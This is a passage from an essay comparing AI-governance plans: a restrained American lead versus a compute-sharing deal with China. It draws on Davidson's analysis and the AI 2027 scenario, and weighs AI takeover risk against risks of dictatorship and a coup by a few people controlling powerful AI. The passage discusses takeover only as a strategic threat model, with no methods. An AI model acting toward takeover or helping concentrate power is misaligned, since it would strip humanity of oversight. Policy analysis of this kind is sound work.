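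Plan C is the closest to the view that a short lead used with restraint is safer than parity. It needs no agreement with China and no data centres in Mongolia. In Bostrom's model, a leader well ahead of its rivals can do safety work that equal competitors can't. Fewer projects would also have the means to start an intelligence explosion. Davidson doesn't endorse Plan C, but he shares one of its supporters' concerns. In the scenario, America has about 80% of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8%. Plan A would change these shares to 35% and 20%, and would give China the best methods. If the deal then collapsed, China's industrial strength might let it win, which he thinks would probably put a single dictator in charge of the world. He still judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of a Chinese victory, but he would like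 a version that preserves more of the present balance.

A brief lead is useful only if the leader is willing to slow down and the lead is long enough to allow it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, slowing down uses up OpenBrain's lead, and regaining it leaves ten to twenty people in control of the world's most powerful AI. Anyone who prefers an American lead on the grounds that a Chinese victory would mean dictatorship also has to explain what would stop one of those people from staging the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.
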